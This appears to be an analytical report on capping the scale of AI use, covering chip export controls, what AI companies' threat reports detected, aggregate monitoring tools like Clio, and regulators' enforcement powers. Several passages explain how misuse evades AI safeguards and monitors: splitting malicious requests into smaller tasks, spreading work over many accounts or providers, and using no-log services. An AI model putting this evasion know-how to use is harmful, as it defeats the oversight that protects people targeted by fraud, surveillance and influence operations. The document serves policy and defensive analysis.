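About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which can do as many operations as the A100 but exchanges data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100, and both chips were legal under the rule. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the 2022 rule never limited the performance of the processors sold to Chinese companies.

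BIS came to believe that such chips could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on communication speed. A data centre chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92.

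The density test was meant to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a chip scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimetres, so its density is 6. If the manufacturer splits the design into three equal chips, each scores 1,600 and still has a density of 6, so each still needs a licence. Splitting it into four would bring each chip below 1,600, but BIS adds up the chips on a circuit board, so the manufacturer would have to sell them on separate boards to avoid the licence. A company could also lower the density by using older technology, but that takes more silicon and electricity for the same work.

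BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) adds a buffer zone below the limit. Companies had to notify BIS before exporting certain chips in this zone to China, and BIS had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. For data centre chips, the zone began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just outside the zone. The US government required a licence for the H20 anyway in April 2025, and agreed to grant licences a few months later.

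Designing a chip to fit the limit differs from structuring a deposit. Export law also forbids deals intended to evade it, but Nvidia was selling a product that the rule allowed. Splitting a $19,000 deposit in two doesn't change the amount in the bank, whereas the buyer of an A800 gets a slower connection. The problem was that BIS had limited a property that Nvidia could reduce without losing much of what its customers wanted.

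### From counting chips to counting data centres

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for China. BIS now decides applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which is about three times as powerful as the A100 that BIS set out to block in 2022.

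Under the relaxed policy, an exporter may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. It must also have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment, so BIS doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's own figures.

A stricter rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed a licence to receive restricted chips, even at their foreign subsidiaries, but they could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export chips to any data centre that will give such companies a "significant volume" of computing power. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

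According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined performance score of more than 12 million, the equivalent of about 760 H200 chips. The count covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, which share work over a network and operate as one. The law firm is already advising operators to consider whether their sites count as linked, and whether to separate the computing power they sell to Chinese companies from the rest.

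Training a large model across unconnected data centres works poorly because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But a company that wanted to hold millions of persuasive conversations using a finished model could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres and lose very little, since one conversation doesn't depend on another. A limit on computing power therefore suits training better than the uses of AI that people want to call "mass".

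The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped the total computing power that most countries could import. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Its caps would have been the most direct limit on scale in any of these regimes, and technology companies and allied governments strongly objected to them.

None of these rules stops outright smuggling. The November rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips involved may have reached China.

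### Which designs worked better

| | Cash reports | Autodiallers | Data exports | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule counts | Dollars in cash | Nothing, since it asks what a machine can do | People or devices | Performance of a chip, and now of a data centre |
| Period | One business day | None | 12 months | None for a chip's performance |
| Who reports | The bank | Nobody, so recipients have to sue | Companies keep records and report some refused deals | The exporter, when it applies for a licence |
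| Is evasion an offence? | Yes, since the 1986 Act | Not separately | Yes | Yes, but designing a chip below the limit is legal |
| First response to a way round | 16 years | 12 years, but courts later rejected it | None yet | One year |

Banks file about 20 million cash reports a year, so compliance is high. One likely reason is that a bank has to count the cash anyway and usually has no reason to hide it, whereas Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake when it interpreted the chip rule. Another likely reason is that a report barely affects the customer, since the deposit still goes ahead. People would have fought harder over a ban on cash deposits above $10,000, and the government would have had to set the figure much higher.

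An offence of evasion seems necessary wherever people can avoid a limit by splitting what it counts. Before 1986, launderers in parts of the United States could openly divide their deposits to stay under the reporting limit. But the banking offence was too broad. A better one would require both an intention to avoid the limit and some connection to the harm the limit is meant to prevent. Congress restricted seizures of split deposits in roughly this way in 2019.

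Being able to revise a limit quickly mattered most where the technology was changing. BIS could rewrite the chip rule in a year because it didn't need a new statute, while telemarketers and their opponents argued for decades over a definition that Congress wrote in 1991. The same freedom let BIS loosen the rule in January 2026, and companies know to lobby an agency that can weaken a limit as quickly as it can tighten one.

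Four cases can't show that any of these features causes better compliance. The regimes differ in almost everything else, including the money at stake and how easily the authorities can detect a breach. Banking combines the most favourable features, so we can't tell which of them matters. The data rule has almost no record. In every regime, the most successful evaders are missing from the evidence because nobody caught them.

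The cases better support the narrower point that a limit fails if it depends on something its subjects can easily give up. Telemarketers gave up random dialling and Nvidia gave up some communication speed, and both kept most of what they wanted. A limit on identical AI messages would probably fail for the same reason, and the election-law count of similar letters might too. The number of people contacted is harder to reduce, at least for someone who wants to reach a whole electorate.

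## Who could measure the scale of AI use and enforce a limit

A cap on the number of people contacted, hacked or monitored works only if somebody can count them. Banks can count cash deposits because they receive the cash. Nobody has such a complete view of an AI operation, since the company that runs the model, the company that runs the network carrying the messages and the customer who gives the orders each see a different part of it.

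### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests, answers, accounts and payments | What customers do with the answers, or their use of other companies' models |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which computers, for how long, and how much data they send | What the computers are working on, unless it also runs the model |
| Social network, phone company or hacked organisation | The accounts, messages or break-ins that reach it | Which model produced them, and what happens elsewhere |
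| Regulator | Documents and models that the law lets it demand | Daily use, unless somebody reports it |
| Customer's own auditors | The purpose of the work, the people affected, and every supplier's tools | Whatever the customer's leaders keep from them |

Anthropic notes that a social network usually discovers an influence operation once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see the operators planning it. But the AI company can no longer see the operation once it goes live. For example, Anthropic banned an account behind a Malaysian election platform with about 1,000 fake profiles on X. The platform's own dashboard credited the profiles with millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify, though X could have counted them. X could not have read the operators' instructions to the AI.

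The best party to count AI use therefore depends on what the AI is used for. Social networks and phone companies can count persuasive messages, and hacked organisations can report break-ins. Monitoring of individuals is harder to count, because an official who reads an AI-written file on someone leaves no trace on any outside network. Only the AI company and the customer's auditors are likely to know how many files there are.

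Cloud providers can measure computing power precisely, but it is a poor guide to the number of people affected. If a rented server running an open model produces 5,000 words a second across many simultaneous conversations, and each conversation needs 1,500 words from the model, the server could hold a million conversations in three and a half days. The bill would be similar to any small business's. Hosting records can be more informative, and Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a French advertising agency partly because they shared hosting.

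Of the groups in the table, only the customer's auditors can both add up the work of every supplier and find out why someone ordered it. The FBI searched for Americans less often after it tightened its approval rules, which suggests that internal controls can work. But auditors need a rule to enforce. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a file on any phone number, so an auditor at the agency would have had no warrants to check.

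### What the companies have caught

AI companies have published the best evidence of what monitoring can detect. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Kind of misuse | Cases described | One of the furthest advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 groups | One person got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Influence operations | 9 | Daily radio broadcasts in the Central African Republic |
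| Surveillance and reconnaissance | 10 | The Malian system, which is in use |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | A guided rocket that a group in Yemen test-fired, apparently without success |
| Biology | 5 | Virus research with both medical and harmful uses, which continued after a ban |
| Fraud | 1 | Dating apps whose AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people |
| Copying Claude's abilities | 7 companies | 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba |

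Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations through its own detection systems and investigations. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner tipped it off about the radio broadcasts, and OpenAI did the same for an operator in Kenya. Anthropic rated eight of the nine on a six-step scale of how far such operations spread. Four were in the lowest two categories, and none was above the fourth. Anthropic may have caught them early, but influence operations also often fail on their own, and it isn't possible to tell from the ratings which explains the limited spread.

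Anthropic caught one commercial platform that profiled Iranian and Gulf social media users at the pilot stage, but it found the Malian surveillance system too late to stop it. The ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude, but the finished system kept running on local computers with a different model.

OpenAI's latest equivalent, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on October 8, 2026 and covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names. OpenAI put the Russian operation, which targeted Latin America, in the fifth category of the scale. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

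The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A count of AI-written messages would therefore have missed much of the most successful operation OpenAI has caught.

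These cases can't show how much misuse the companies miss, because undetected operations don't appear in any report. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and novel. Apart from one copying campaign, none involved its strongest models. Better safeguards probably explain part of this, but users of those models may also be better at hiding misuse.

### Why the total is hard to add up

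A company can ban an account without knowing the size of the operation behind it. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single attempt to copy its model, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

In principle, mass use is easier to detect than targeted use because the company has more chances to catch it. A classifier that catches one improper request in ten will probably miss a single request, but it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of fifty. This assumes that the classifier's result on each request is independent of the others, which is optimistic if the requests are nearly identical. Catching one request also may not expose the rest. If the fifty requests come from fifty accounts that the company cannot connect, it will close about five accounts and the other 45 or so will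 continue.

Operators also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. The 2025 report of the same title describes a probably Russian group that used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. If three companies each limited a customer to reaching 10,000 people, an operator using all three could reach 30,000. The companies already share information about operations they have caught, but enforcing a joint cap would require them to compare records of customers nobody suspects.

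AI companies can't count some uses of their models. An open model on a private computer sends no requests to the company that developed it, and a military customer may run a model on a classified network that the company can't see. Other customers, such as law firms and hospitals, have good reasons to want an agreement that the company will keep no record of their requests, but this prevents it from adding up requests over time. Anthropic investigated a platform that used a service that kept no records to give virologists access to Claude from countries where it isn't offered. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

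Even a complete record of conversations can fail to reveal misuse. The dating apps in Anthropic's report used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged about 2.4 million messages with users in two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A reviewer had to look beyond the conversations to discover that customers were paying to talk to people who did not exist.

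AI companies already count how much text their models process for every paying developer, because they bill for it. This makes a text limit cheap to enforce, as the reporting rule was for banks. But the limit could not distinguish a translation of a long novel from short files on a thousand people, because both could use the same amount of text.

### Watching everyone to find mass misuse

To find mass misuse, a company has to examine the conversations of customers it has no reason to suspect. If it stores them all for later review, that is bulk collection under the National Research Council's definition, since hardly any of the customers are targets. If software scans everything and keeps only what looks suspicious, the Council would count only the saved material as collected. The European Court of Human Rights would probably still consider the scanning an interference with privacy if a government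 did it.

Most of the people such a search turns up may be harmless. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also connected nine accounts to a Russian group designing attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

Monitoring by an AI company differs from monitoring by a state because customers accept the company's terms and can go elsewhere, and the worst the company can do by itself is close their accounts. But the information doesn't always stay with the company. Anthropic shares some findings with governments, so it can act as an intelligence source for them. It expects AI companies to keep learning things about threats that governments don't know, partly because researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" to the model.

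A law requiring AI companies to search for mass misuse would further weaken the distinction. American courts generally apply the Fourth Amendment to a private company's search only if the company acts for the government. Mandatory monitoring could therefore face a constitutional challenge that voluntary monitoring avoids.

### Counting groups instead of reading conversations

Aggregate analysis is meant to reduce this intrusion by describing what groups of users do without showing anyone's conversation. Anthropic introduced an early example, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small and finally checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn how many conversations are about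 job applications, but not who is applying.

Clio can also reveal misuse that is visible only in aggregate. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

Anthropic later used the method for its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use AI at work. OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in 2025, in which software classified the messages so that researchers did not have to read them. Urania, developed by Google researchers the same year, adds differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the published results.

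These methods still expose some information. Software reads every conversation in the sample, so the methods do not help people who object to that. A description of a group of conversations can also be sensitive even if it names no one. For example, a government could learn a lot from a sudden rise in conversations about organising a strike in a minority language. And when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, authorised staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations back to particular accounts. Staff need to do this to ban anyone, but it means those users are no longer counted anonymously.

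The privacy protections also make it harder to enforce a cap. If an analysis hides groups with too few accounts, it will hide a single account that writes files on a million people. Aggregate analysis is much better at estimating how common a use is, so a regulator could use it to decide whether a limit is needed, but would need other records to enforce one.

### Can OpenAI verify its limits on the Pentagon?

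OpenAI makes a stronger claim for monitoring by a supplier, saying that its classifiers and security-cleared staff can verify that the Pentagon stays within the company's red lines. Asked whether the agreement will enable mass surveillance of Americans, OpenAI says it is "confident that this cannot happen."

OpenAI would probably notice if the Pentagon fed it every American's messages. Its staff may also understand the context of a request better than a classifier can. But to verify that something never happens, a company has to catch every case, and experience with ordinary customers suggests that this is hard. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller tasks. OpenAI's safeguards may be better, and military analysts may have less to hide, but outsiders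 can't check either point because the work is classified.

The cleared staff also depend on the government they are meant to check, because it grants their security clearances and can withdraw them. An independent inspector with access to both OpenAI's logs and the Pentagon's case files would make the claim much more credible. The inspector could find out, for example, whether a list of phones at a mosque was one of three such lists or one of three thousand.

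### What each party can do about a breach

An AI company can suspend an account within minutes without proving anything in court. This is useful against a campaign in progress, but the operator can often return or switch to another model. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. A mistaken ban can also harm a business that relies on the model, and the business may have no independent body to appeal to.

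For a large customer, the equivalent is ending the contract, which OpenAI says it could do if the Pentagon breaks its terms. The threat is strongest when the customer can't easily replace the supplier. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies, so it would lose less by defying one of them than if it relied on a single supplier.

The European Union has stronger powers over developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, which is the percentage for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, the AI Act sets the maximum at €35 million or 7%. The Commission's AI Office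 shares enforcement with national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The fines for general-purpose models apply to developers that neglect their own duties, such as reducing the risk of manipulation, and not to customers that contact too many people. The regulator is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in its evaluation unit. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. It also reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had given the Commission their point of contact for enforcement.

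The EU has opened a channel for public complaints and a confidential one for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. The whistleblower channel may prove more useful than the power to demand documents, because an employee can report a use that the regulator would not have known to ask about.

Prosecutors can charge people who have already lost their accounts, and prison is a much greater deterrent than a ban. But they need an offence, enough proof and a suspect they can arrest. Hacking and fraud are crimes even with one victim, so a court can convict without knowing the full scale. Compiling files on a million people from lawfully purchased data may not be a crime. Many of the surveillance operators Anthropic caught also seem to have been working for the governments that would have to prosecute them.
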